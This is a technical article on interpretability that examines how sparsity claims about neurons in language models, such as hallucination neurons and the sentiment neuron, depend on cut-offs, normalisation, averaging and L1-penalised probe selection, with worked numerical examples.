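# Sparsity claims about neurons in language models, and when the sparsity comes from the measurement

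## What it means to say that a few neurons carry a behaviour

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained neural networks, has repeatedly found that some behaviour of a language model depends on very few of its neurons. If such a finding holds, researchers can study a short list of neurons instead of the hundreds of thousands or millions in the model. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. In the six models tested, the share ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 neurons per thousand.

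The claim that a few neurons carry hallucination could mean that hallucination is localized in those neurons. It could also mean only that they correlate with hallucination well enough for a classifier to use them, while many other neurons correlate with it just as well. These two claims need different evidence.

### Neurons in a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and it is a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately.

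The MLP block multiplies its input vector x by a matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the width of the residual stream. Many recent models add a gate, so that the hidden layer is z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), where σ is the nonlinearity and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The block outputs h = W_down z.

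A neuron is one entry of z, the hidden layer after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Its value on a given token is its activation. Since the down-projection is linear, a neuron's contribution to the output is its activation times one fixed column of W_down, so only the amount of the contribution changes from token to token, not its direction.

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used this total when re-examining the hallucination result. A tenth of a percent of the total would be 348 neurons. Gao and colleagues give a share of 0.10 per thousand for this model, which is about 35 neurons.

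### Four claims that share the word "sparse"

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active, or active above some cut-off, on a given input. It is only weak evidence that few neurons carry a behaviour, because different inputs can activate different neurons. For example, if each question activates only 20 of a network's 1,000 neurons, but a different 20 each time, 50 questions can involve every neuron.

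Predictive sparsity means that a classifier that reads only a few neurons predicts the behaviour well. To build this classifier, called a probe, researchers record activations on labelled examples, here true and false answers, and fit a simple model, usually logistic regression, to predict the label. They then score it on held-out examples, which were not used in the fitting. This matters a great deal in the hallucination study, where the probe has 348,160 possible inputs and only about 2,000 responses to learn from, because a classifier with so many inputs can match its training labels by accident. A common score is AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no decision threshold, so Gao and colleagues switched to it when they moved a probe to another version of a model, in which activations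 had shifted in size.

Causal sparsity means that changing only a few neurons changes the behaviour, or that keeping only a few preserves it. Researchers test for it by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then rerunning the model to see what changes. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one is slow, so researchers often rank them first by an attribution score, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to an output, usually by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked neurons by their importance to an emotion and zeroed the highest-ranked ones in each layer. The emotion score fell sharply with two and four neurons per layer and then hardly changed, even at 128. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few neurons, although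 two per layer add up over a deep network, and the score measured an internal representation of emotion, not the text the model wrote.

The strongest claim is unique localisation, which means that these particular neurons carry the behaviour and no others could stand in for them. An ablation with a random control does not establish this. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a sentiment direction from the residual stream of three language models. Sentiment classification got worse, whereas removing random directions of equal length reduced performance by at most 0.88 percentage points. The experiment tested a direction rather than a neuron, but the same reasoning applies. The control makes it unlikely that removing just any direction of that length would have had the same effect. However, another direction that was not among the random ones could matter as much, so the paper explicitly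 does not claim to have found the unique cause.

A small example shows how the second claim can hold while the fourth fails. Suppose that ten neurons in Gemma 3 4B all copy one signal, which is 1 when the model is about to hallucinate and 0 otherwise, and that the output depends on their sum. A probe that reads any one of the ten scores a perfect AUROC, so predictive sparsity holds with a single neuron. A selection method that favours short lists may well return just one, but which one depends on chance details of the data or the fitting procedure, and a fresh sample may produce another. Unique localisation fails because all ten neurons are equally good answers. When the signal is 1, ablating the chosen neuron lowers the sum only from ten to nine, so the behaviour may barely change.

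If the network is rewired so that its output depends only on the seventh neuron, all ten activations stay the same, so probing them cannot distinguish the new network from the original. But ablating the seventh neuron now abolishes the behaviour, while ablating the other nine has no effect.

In this example, finding the nine substitutes refutes the claim that one particular neuron carries the signal, but the signal is still extremely sparse, because ten neurons out of 348,160 is about 0.003%.

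### The sentiment neuron and what came after

In the best-known early case, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It read text one byte at a time and carried a state forward, and its "neurons" were the 4,096 units of that state. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which drives most weights to zero, did well with very few labelled examples, so the researchers looked for a small number of important units. They found one unit that, with a threshold applied to its value, classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the model generated text produced positive or negative reviews.

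The other 4,095 units add little to a classifier's accuracy once it has this one. That could be because they hold little information about sentiment, or because they hold the same information as this unit. The accuracies therefore do not support the suggestion by Radford and colleagues that almost all the model's information about sentiment sat in this one unit.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, retrained the classifier, and lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on any of four datasets. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review excerpts, accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87%, a negligible gain. The neuron alone came closest to the full set of neurons on IMDB, where it fell 0.8 points short, compared with about three points on each of the other three datasets.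 In most of 1,000 random draws, 100 neurons together beat the sentiment neuron on the Treebank. This compares a hundred neurons with one, so it is weaker evidence against the neuron than it may seem, but it does show that sentiment information is widely available in the rest of the state.

Part of the apparent concentration also came from where in the text the researchers read the state. The original method used the state at the end of the text, and adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank example cut accuracy to 52%. When the state was averaged over the whole text, accuracy under the same attack was 89%, and the classifier's large weights were spread over more neurons.

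Still, when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with its sign reversed. Their deletion test does not affect the steering result, because they removed the neuron from a classifier and did not change the language model. There is therefore good evidence that the sentiment neuron shows predictive sparsity and some evidence that it has causal influence, but no evidence that it is the only place where the network stores sentiment.

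Later work extended the search to other behaviours. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes 20 recurrent models of Italian in which ablating three of 1,300 units brought long-range gender agreement close to chance in the hardest conditions. Researchers then turned to transformers. Dai and colleagues proposed "knowledge neurons" for factual recall, though later researchers questioned whether intervening on them shows where a fact is stored. Wang and colleagues described "skill neurons", whose activations predict a task's labels, and confirmed that similar tasks share more of them than dissimilar tasks do. Chen and colleagues reported that intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. The 2025 work on hallucination neurons continues this research.

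### Why neurons are a doubtful unit, and why they may still work

For much of this period, many interpretability researchers thought that single neurons were the wrong units to study. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons that match one clean concept seem rare in large language models. They studied an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. An n-dimensional space can contain only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but it can contain exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each feature one of these directions, with some interference between features.

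The interference does little harm if features seldom occur together. In one of their toy networks, five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. "Sparse" has yet another meaning here, because it describes how rarely a feature appears in the data rather than how many neurons represent it.

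*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the same arrangement in real language models. Three neurons in one layer of a one-billion-parameter model responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination tested. A few neurons can therefore identify a feature together even when none of them is specific to it.

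Individual neurons might be meaningful because of the nonlinearity in the MLP block. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to the residual stream and undid it in every matrix that reads from the stream, the model would compute the same thing, but every coordinate would have changed. The architecture therefore gives no coordinate of the stream a special meaning. The hidden layer of an MLP block is different because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so a rotation before it changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. In trained models, coordinates of the residual stream do turn out to be special, even though the architecture does not require it. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports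 this and provisionally attributes it to Adam, a common training algorithm.

Some of the pessimism about neurons may have come from how sparsity was measured. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons counted coordinates of the MLP output, after the down-projection. A single neuron writes to many of those coordinates, so a behaviour that depends on one neuron can seem spread across many. When they counted neurons before the down-projection, the sets needed for subject–verb agreement were about a hundred times smaller.

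Even a neuron with one clear meaning may have little effect on the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on French text. In a model with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one raised the model's prediction error on French by 8%; in a model with about 524,000, it raised the error by 0.2%. Selectivity for French is evidence of predictive sparsity, but in the larger model it came with almost no causal effect.

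### What auditing and steering require

People who want to use the neurons have the most reason to care which of the four claims is true. An auditor who wants a warning signal for hallucinations needs only predictive sparsity. It does not matter to the auditor whether nine other neurons would have worked equally well, as long as the chosen ones keep predicting hallucinations on new kinds of input.

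Steering a model by turning neurons up or down requires causal sparsity, and the neurons must also do little else. Gao and colleagues chose the size of their set partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with those neurons suppressed, because a larger set risked including neurons necessary for language in general. They concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying neurons is not yet an adequate way to control a model.

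Removal is the most demanding use of such a claim. A developer who deletes a set of neurons and declares the behaviour gone is relying on unique localisation, and would be wrong in the ten-neuron example. Cavus and colleagues make the general point that "sparse predictive structure can coexist with non-unique neuron selection".

An auditor who wrongly concludes from a poor measurement that neurons are not sparse, and gives up on them, also takes on unnecessary approximation error and computation. The usual alternative is to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that re-expresses the model's activations in new units meant to be easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues note that these units only approximate the original model and leave some of it unexplained, and that following them through the model's training takes additional computation.

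## Counting neurons: how cut-offs, normalisation and averaging set the number

To say whether a behaviour depends on 35 neurons or 3,500, researchers need a score for every neuron and a rule that turns the scores into a count. The choice of rule can change the count a great deal. Suppose some measure of importance gives the ten neurons in a layer the scores 40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 100.

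Counting neurons with at least 10% of the total score gives three. Counting those with at least 10% of the largest score lowers the cut-off from 10 to 4 and gives seven. Another rule takes the smallest set of neurons whose scores reach 80% of the total, which has five neurons because the top four reach only 78. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the scores divided by the sum of their squares, or 10,000/2,258, which is about 4.4. It equals n when n neurons have equal scores and all others have zero, so it works as an effective number of neurons.

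Now add an eleventh neuron that is active on every input and has a score of 900. The total rises to 1,000, and the new neuron holds 90% of it. The first three counts all fall to 1 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.2, although the other ten neurons have not changed. Anyone using these numbers to study a particular behaviour would conclude that the behaviour had become far more concentrated, even if the new neuron has nothing specifically to do with it.

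### What the common measures leave out

The Gini index and the Hoyer measure give a degree of sparsity between 0 and 1 instead of a number of neurons, and both are 0 when all scores are equal. The Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, is 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ/C)(N − k + ½)/N, where c₁ to c_N are the scores sorted from smallest to largest and C is their total. The Hoyer measure is (√N − L1/L2)/(√N − 1), where L1 is the sum of the absolute scores and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The participation ratio is (L1/L2)².

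The table shows each measure's value for the ten scores, for the ten scores plus the neuron at 900, and for the ten scores plus 90 neurons that score zero.

| Measure | Ten scores | Plus one neuron at 900 | Plus 90 neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with at least 10% of the total | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Neurons with at least 10% of the largest | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Smallest set reaching 80% of the total | 5 | 1 | 5 |
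| Participation ratio | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Gini index | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six requirements. Sparsity should fall when part of a large score moves to a smaller one, and when every score rises by the same amount. It should rise when one score grows very large, and when the list gains neurons with a score of zero. It should stay the same when every score doubles, and when the whole list is duplicated. Only the Gini index meets all six. The Hoyer measure fails the last requirement, since duplicating the ten scores lowers it from 0.49 to 0.43.

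The Gini index meets all six criteria, but it is not the best choice for every question about neurons. Adding the 90 silent neurons raises the index from 0.52 to 0.95 but doesn't change how many neurons someone would need to inspect. A wide model can therefore look much sparser than a narrow one even when the same number of neurons perform the same computation in both.

A count of neurons above a cut-off doesn't reflect how far each score is from the cut-off, so a neuron just below it counts the same as one at zero. If the cut-off is a fixed value rather than a share of the total or the maximum, multiplying all scores by a constant can also change the count. Very different sets of scores can have nearly the same participation ratio. One neuron with a score of 50 and fifty neurons with a score of 1 give a ratio of 3.9, almost the same as four equal neurons, though ablating the fifty low-scoring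 neurons might have a large effect. None of the measures depends on which neurons have the high scores, so two prompts can have identical values without sharing any important neurons.

The result also depends on what the scores measure. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) used the ratio L2/L1 to study a recurrent language model. When the word to be predicted was common, the gradients at the top recurrent layer were concentrated in fewer units, but the activations there were not.

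### Exact zeros and near-zeros

Many earlier transformers used ReLU, a function that replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Counting active neurons in such a model seems to need no cut-off, because each activation is either zero or positive. Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted this way in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. On average, an input to an MLP block activated 3.0% of the neurons in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, an image model. At the start of T5's training the share was about half, as expected from random weights. The image model normally uses GELU, a smooth function, which the researchers replaced with ReLU so that they could count zeros. Its accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58% as a result.

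These percentages are weak evidence of whether a few neurons carry a behaviour. When Li and colleagues trained the image model on entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active, so this kind of sparsity does not require the network to have learned meaningful categories. They also found that wider models had a lower percentage of active neurons but a larger number of them, so a researcher would have more active neurons to examine in the model that was sparser by percentage.

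Most current models do not use plain ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design in its family is SwiGLU, a gated MLP block whose nonlinear function is SiLU. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the input becomes more negative. An input of −1 gives −0.27 and −5 gives −0.03, but almost no input gives exactly zero. Counting non-zero activations would therefore make practically every neuron look active and hide any sparsity.

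Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, replaced the test for zero with a cut-off on the size of each neuron's output, meaning the length of the vector it adds to the MLP block's output. In LLaMA-2 7B, which uses SiLU, most neurons had small outputs and a few had large ones. Dropping the 70% with the smallest outputs on each token lowered average benchmark performance by about 1%, and dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. Even in ReLU models, they found considerably more negligible neurons by this criterion than by counting zeros, because many neurons with activations above zero also contribute almost nothing.

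Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) report more recent measurements in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. For each token, they kept the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations added up to at least a chosen fraction of the total, as in the 80% rule above, and set the rest to zero. They then found the largest share of neurons they could set to zero this way while the model kept 99% of its accuracy. Among instruction-tuned models, this share ranged from 44% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 84% in Gemma 3 27B. It tended to increase with model size, though not in every case.

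For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the removable share was 62.8%, so about 129,000 of its 348,160 neurons were in use on an average token. This is compatible with the 35 or so hallucination neurons in the same model, because those are the neurons a classifier reads, not all the neurons the model needs for its general abilities. The share also depends on where it is measured. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed entries from the gate's output alone, before its multiplication with the other projection, they could remove only 36.0%.

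The researchers also compared different cut-off rules. Keeping a fixed number of neurons gave almost the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as keeping a fixed fraction of the total, whereas a cut-off relative to the largest activation did worse in some settings. This partly answers the worry raised by the ten scores, because the choice of rule seems to matter less when researchers fix how much accuracy they are willing to lose instead of the cut-off. But the 1% tolerance is also a choice, and the share of neurons they could remove varied considerably between tasks.

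Neuroscientists face similar problems when they record from single cells. In studies of the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, researchers have shown patients about 100 pictures and counted a response whenever a cell's firing crossed a threshold. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, fitted a statistical model to such counts. For the hippocampus, the best fit had 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of the pictures and the other 93% responding to only 0.1%. Most cells in the second group would not respond to any of 100 pictures, so reports of responsive cells are heavily biased towards the first group. On these figures, about 92% of cells that respond to two or more pictures would come from the 7%. A different definition, by Treves and Rolls, gives a sparsity of 30–40%. It equals the participation ratio over pictures divided by the number of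 pictures. Suppose a cell fires once for each of 99 pictures and ten times for the last. With a threshold of five spikes, it responds to 1% of the pictures, but the Treves–Rolls value is 60% because it includes the weak background firing.

### CETT and the problem of normalisation

The hallucination study scores neurons with a metric called CETT, which researchers have defined in at least three ways. The letters originally stood for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang and colleagues introduced the metric to decide how small a neuron's output must be before one can drop the neuron. Let nᵢ be the vector that neuron i adds to the block's output, and let D be the set of neurons whose vectors are shorter than some cut-off. Then

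CETT = ‖Σ nᵢ over the neurons in D‖ / ‖Σ nᵢ over all neurons‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The researchers chose an upper limit for this error and then found the largest cut-off that stayed below it. They needed a different cut-off for each model and layer, because neurons in later layers had larger outputs on average. In their experiments with smaller models, performance held up until the error reached about 0.2, whichever activation function the model used.

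In this original form, CETT is a property of a whole set of neurons, and the lengths of their separate outputs are not enough to calculate it. Suppose that D contains 1,000 neurons, each with an output 1% as long as the block's. If the output vectors are all perpendicular, their sum is about 32% as long as the block's output. If they form opposed pairs that cancel, their sum is zero, and removing all 1,000 neurons does not change the block's output.

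Gao and colleagues turned CETT into a score for single neurons. If z is a neuron's activation, w is its column of W_down and h is the output of the block, the score is |z|·‖w‖/‖h‖. This is the original formula with one neuron in D. Including w makes sense because a neuron with a high activation can still have little effect if its column is short. But the scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole, although the paper describes them as fractions of the information flow. For example, if one neuron adds 5 in some direction and another subtracts 4 in the same direction, the block's output is 1 and the neurons score 5 and 4.

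The third version appears in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026), which tests whether hallucination neurons found in one subject area work in another. Vaddi and Vaddi say they follow the procedure of Gao and colleagues, but they expand the acronym as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits" and print the score as z·‖w‖, which keeps the sign of the activation and does not divide by the layer's output. Their code may differ from the printed formula. Their equation for the MLP block also adds the gate and up projections, which Llama and similar models multiply, and this suggests that the equations are not a careful record of what they ran. If they did run the score as printed, any difference between their results and those of Gao and colleagues could come partly from the score, not only from the change of subject area.

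On a single token, the division does not change the ranking of neurons within a layer, because they all have the same divisor, but it does affect comparisons between layers. Suppose a neuron in an early layer adds a vector of length 1 to an output of length 5, and a neuron in a late layer adds a vector of length 4 to an output of length 80. The late neuron ranks first before the division, by 4 to 1, but the early neuron ranks first after it, by 0.2 to 0.05.

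Dividing by the length of the layer's output can also change how neurons within a layer rank when researchers average over tokens. Suppose the output has length 100 on one token and length 2 on another. Neuron A contributes 10 to the first and 1 to the second, and neuron B contributes 20 and 0.5. B has the higher average contribution, 10.25 against 5.5, but after division A has the higher average score, 0.30 against 0.225. Neither ranking is wrong, but the first gives most weight to tokens on which the whole layer is very active, while the second weights tokens more evenly.

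### Outliers, always-active neurons and layers

Dividing by the layer's output also makes each neuron's score depend on all the others. Suppose one neuron has a very large output whenever the model gives a false answer, which raises the length of the layer's output from 5 to 50. Another neuron that contributes a steady 1 then scores 0.2 on true answers and 0.02 on false ones. A probe could use that neuron, or any other steady neuron in the layer, as a marker of hallucination, although only the first neuron's output has changed. Someone might conclude that the signal is widespread, or a method that favours short lists of neurons might pick a steady one and miss the one that changed.

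Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in some layers of Gemma 3 27B, especially in the gate's output. They attributed it to "massive activations", a few entries so large that they make up most of the total. Next to such an entry, the smallest activations can be lost to rounding, so neurons seem inactive even when the rule is to keep 100% of the total. The researchers did not investigate further, but they warned that cut-offs chosen with massive activations present might be unstable on unfamiliar data.

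An always-active neuron, such as the one with a score of 900 above, is easier to deal with. Subtracting each neuron's average over a varied set of texts removes most of the 900, and comparing true with false answers removes whatever is the same in both. Removing the constant part makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes hallucinations, but not for one who wants the smallest set of neurons that keeps the model working, because the model may depend heavily on the always-active neuron for everything it does.

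Some researchers also divide by each neuron's standard deviation to make neurons with very different ranges comparable. This can introduce the opposite distortion, because a neuron whose activation normally varies by 0.0001 gets a high score when it changes by 0.001, even if that change has no effect on the output.

Researchers also have to choose whether to rank neurons within each layer or across the whole model. Suppose one layer has scores of 50, 40 and 30 and another has 3, 2 and 1. The top two neurons across the model are both in the first layer, but taking the top neuron from each layer gives scores of 50 and 3. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* ranked neurons within each layer and zeroed the same number in every layer. This method spreads the chosen neurons across the layers by design, so their spread is not evidence of where the behaviour is. Ranking across the model avoids this problem, but if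 the scores are not normalised, it can favour later layers simply because their outputs are larger.

A percentage also depends on the total number of neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi give about 917,000 neuron features for Llama-3.1-8B, but the dimensions they state, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, multiply to 458,752. A set of 100 neurons would be 0.011% of the first total and 0.022% of the second. For Qwen2.5-3B they state a layer width of 8,960, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues list 11,008, which would add about 74,000 neurons to the total. Differences of this size do not affect a claim that fewer than 0.1% of neurons suffice, but they do affect comparisons of exact percentages across models.

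### Averaging over prompts and tokens

So far each neuron has had one score, but in practice it has a separate score on every token of every prompt. Suppose researchers test 100 prompts, and each depends on five neurons that no other prompt depends on. The researchers get 500 neurons if they combine the top five from each prompt, but only five if they average each neuron's score over all the prompts and then take the top five.

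The five neurons with the highest average scores may not be among the 500 that rank in the top five on individual prompts. If each of the 500 scores 10 on one prompt and 0 on the other 99, its average is 0.1. A neuron that scores 0.2 on every prompt ranks above all of them, although it is not in the top five on any prompt. Ranking by average favours neurons that contribute a little on every prompt, and it can make a behaviour that uses different neurons for different inputs appear to depend on a few shared ones.

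Combining the lists has the opposite weakness, because the combined list tends to grow with the number of prompts. If one neuron matters on every prompt and the other four places in each top five go to random neurons, 100 prompts still produce about 400 neurons. It is more informative to count how many prompts each neuron is listed for. In this example, one neuron would appear 100 times and nearly all the others once.

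Real networks can use few neurons on any one input but many across a large set of inputs. In the first layer of a trained T5 model, Li and colleagues found that about 93.5% of neurons were active on less than a tenth of roughly 410,000 tokens, but every neuron was active on at least one. In a model that used squared ReLU, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of a token's active neurons that had also been active on the previous token. This overlap was about 5% in layers where about 2% of neurons were active at a time, and about 30% where about 7% were active. Both figures are above chance, but even neighbouring tokens mostly used different neurons.

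A stable count of active neurons can hide changes in which neurons are active. Szatkowski and colleagues studied LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by refining a whole passage over many steps instead of adding one word at a time. The average share of active neurons rose only slightly over these steps, but their overlap with the neurons active at the first step dropped rapidly. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons active at both steps divided by the number active at either.

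The choice of tokens raises the same problem within a single response. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and only one token contains the factual claim. A neuron that scores 1 on that token and 0 elsewhere averages 0.05, which is lower than a neuron that scores 0.1 on every token. On the factual token alone, the first neuron scores ten times as high as the second. To avoid this dilution, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words that contained the answer, then averaged the scores separately over those tokens and over the rest. They included the second average in the training data as a negative example, so that the probe would not select neurons that are active throughout a response.

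This probably makes the signal clearer, but the procedure may miss neurons that help cause a false answer. It selects for neurons that are active while the model writes that answer. Activity just before the answer, when the model might be settling on what to write, goes into the "other" group, where the training label is always negative.

### Signed scores and activation ranges

Attribution scores can be positive or negative, because a neuron can push the model towards an output or away from it. If a neuron scores +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half, its average is zero and it drops out of the ranking, even though it matters on every prompt. Averaging absolute values keeps the neuron in the ranking but discards the direction of its effect.

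Shares of a total are also unreliable when some scores are positive and others negative. Suppose four neurons have scores of +50, −45, +3 and +2. The signed total is 10, so the first neuron's share is 500%, and all four pass a cut-off of 10% of the total in absolute size. If the researcher adds up absolute values instead, the total is 100 and only the first two pass. The signed total measures the net effect and the absolute total measures the amount of activity, so a paper needs to state which one it used.

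The CETT score of Gao and colleagues is a ratio of lengths, so it has no sign. In a gated MLP block, a neuron's activation can be negative, which reverses the direction of its output. If a neuron had an activation of +2 on true answers and −2 on false ones, its activation would separate the two groups perfectly. But if the layer's output were equally long in both cases, the neuron's score would be the same for both, and the probe could not use it. If the score kept the sign, as in the formula that Vaddi and Vaddi print, the probe could easily find the neuron.

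Treating a neuron as either on or off causes a similar loss. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations for texts about different subjects and found that each subject tended to have its own range of values within a unit. In one unit of a Llama model, for example, mid-range values went with science and technology news, while the upper end included more business content. A single cut-off between the two would make the unit seem to respond specifically to business content, and a lower one would hide the distinction between the subjects.

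The units in that study are coordinates of a layer's hidden-state vector, so its figures may not apply to MLP neurons, the sense of "neuron" used here. The study does show how a generous cut-off can produce overlap. In GPT-2, the researchers took the top 30% of units for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones, and more than 60% of the units overlapped. Two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their units.

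Haider and colleagues then tried to erase one subject at a time by intervening on a unit only when its activation fell within that subject's range. They defined the range as the average plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations. Compared with masking the whole unit, this reduced damage to other subjects by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in the Llama model.

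## Selecting neurons: what sparse regression and large searches return

Instead of setting a cut-off by hand, many researchers fit a probe with an L1 penalty and count the neurons with nonzero weights, or score every neuron in the model and keep the best. But L1-penalised regression can return a short list even when the signal is spread over many neurons, and a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons can return one even when there is no signal.

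### Why an L1 penalty gives short answers

Suppose researchers standardise every neuron's score, and the label too, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. L1-penalised regression, or the lasso, then finds the weights wᵢ that minimise

½ · mean (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where y is the label, xᵢ is the score of neuron i and λ is the strength of the penalty.

When all weights are zero, giving a tiny positive weight ε to a neuron whose correlation with the label is c lowers the error term by about cε and adds λε to the penalty. This reduces their sum only if c is greater than λ. When λ is 0.1, a neuron with a correlation of 0.09 gets a weight of exactly zero, even if its relation to the label is real. If the neurons are uncorrelated with each other, each neuron's final weight is c − λ when c exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. Negative correlations work the same way with the sign reversed.

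An L2 penalty, used in ridge regression, adds (λ/2) Σ wᵢ² instead. A tiny weight ε increases the penalty by only λε²/2, much less than the gain of cε, so any neuron with a non-zero correlation gets some weight. Ridge regression therefore doesn't produce a short list on its own. The elastic net adds both penalties, and its L1 part still sets weights to zero.

For example, suppose 100 uncorrelated neurons have correlations with the label of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.100. All are related to the label, and together they explain 34% of its variance. Sparse regression selects five neurons with a penalty of 0.095, 50 with a penalty of 0.05 and 90 with a penalty of 0.01. The shortest list is clearly misleading here, because its five neurons explain only 5% of the variance. But when neurons correlate with each other, a short list can predict almost as well as a long one, so comparing their predictive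 performance no longer reveals that the short list omits related neurons.

Choosing the penalty by its accuracy on separate data does not make the number of inputs the lasso keeps a reliable measure of how many matter. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, simulated small regressions with eight inputs and 20 training examples, and used a validation set to choose the penalty. The lasso kept a median of five inputs when three had true non-zero weights, and six when all eight had equal non-zero weights. Prediction error distinguished the two cases better. The lasso had a lower median error than ridge regression in the sparse case (3.06 against 4.49) and a higher one in the dense case (3.87 against 2.84).

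Researchers who study language models often choose a penalty partly because it selects few neurons. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons associated with fabricated references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 1,769,472 neurons. They chose the penalty using a score that rewarded a high AUROC and a small share of non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues, who selected about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, also considered the effects of suppressing the selected neurons when they chose the penalty. Cavus and colleagues used one fixed penalty and selected between two and nine neurons, depending on the dataset and on which of two Gemma models they tested. They also labelled the answers differently from Gao and colleagues, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But none of these counts of hallucination neurons would hold under every penalty.

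The selection also depends on the scale of the scores. A neuron whose score varies by 0.001 needs a weight 1,000 times as large as one whose score varies by 1 to have the same effect on the prediction, so its penalty is 1,000 times as large. Without standardisation, L1 regression therefore favours neurons whose scores vary more, and two studies that scale their scores differently can get different lists with the same λ.

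### Two neurons that predict almost equally well

Let neurons 1 and 2 have correlations c₁ and c₂ with the label, with c₁ the larger, and let r be their correlation with each other. As researchers lower λ from a high value, neuron 1 enters the model when λ falls below c₁. While it is the only neuron in the model, its weight is c₁ − λ. Neuron 2 can then help only with the part of the label that neuron 1 leaves unexplained, and its covariance with that part is c₂ − r(c₁ − λ). It enters when this quantity exceeds λ, which happens when

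λ < (c₂ − r c₁)/(1 − r).

With c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.48 and r = 0.9, the limit is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. For every penalty from 0.3 up to 0.5, the regression selects neuron 1 alone. Yet in an unpenalised regression, neuron 2 alone would explain 23% of the label's variance, compared with 25% for neuron 1 alone and 25.5% for both together.

The table shows the weights of neurons 1 and 2 under each penalty. The elastic net here has a fixed L2 part of 0.4, and λ is its L1 part.

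| λ | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.22 and 0.19 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 and 0 | 0.23 and 0.19 | 0.06 and 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.27 and 0.20 | 0.15 and 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 and 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.19 and 0.15 |

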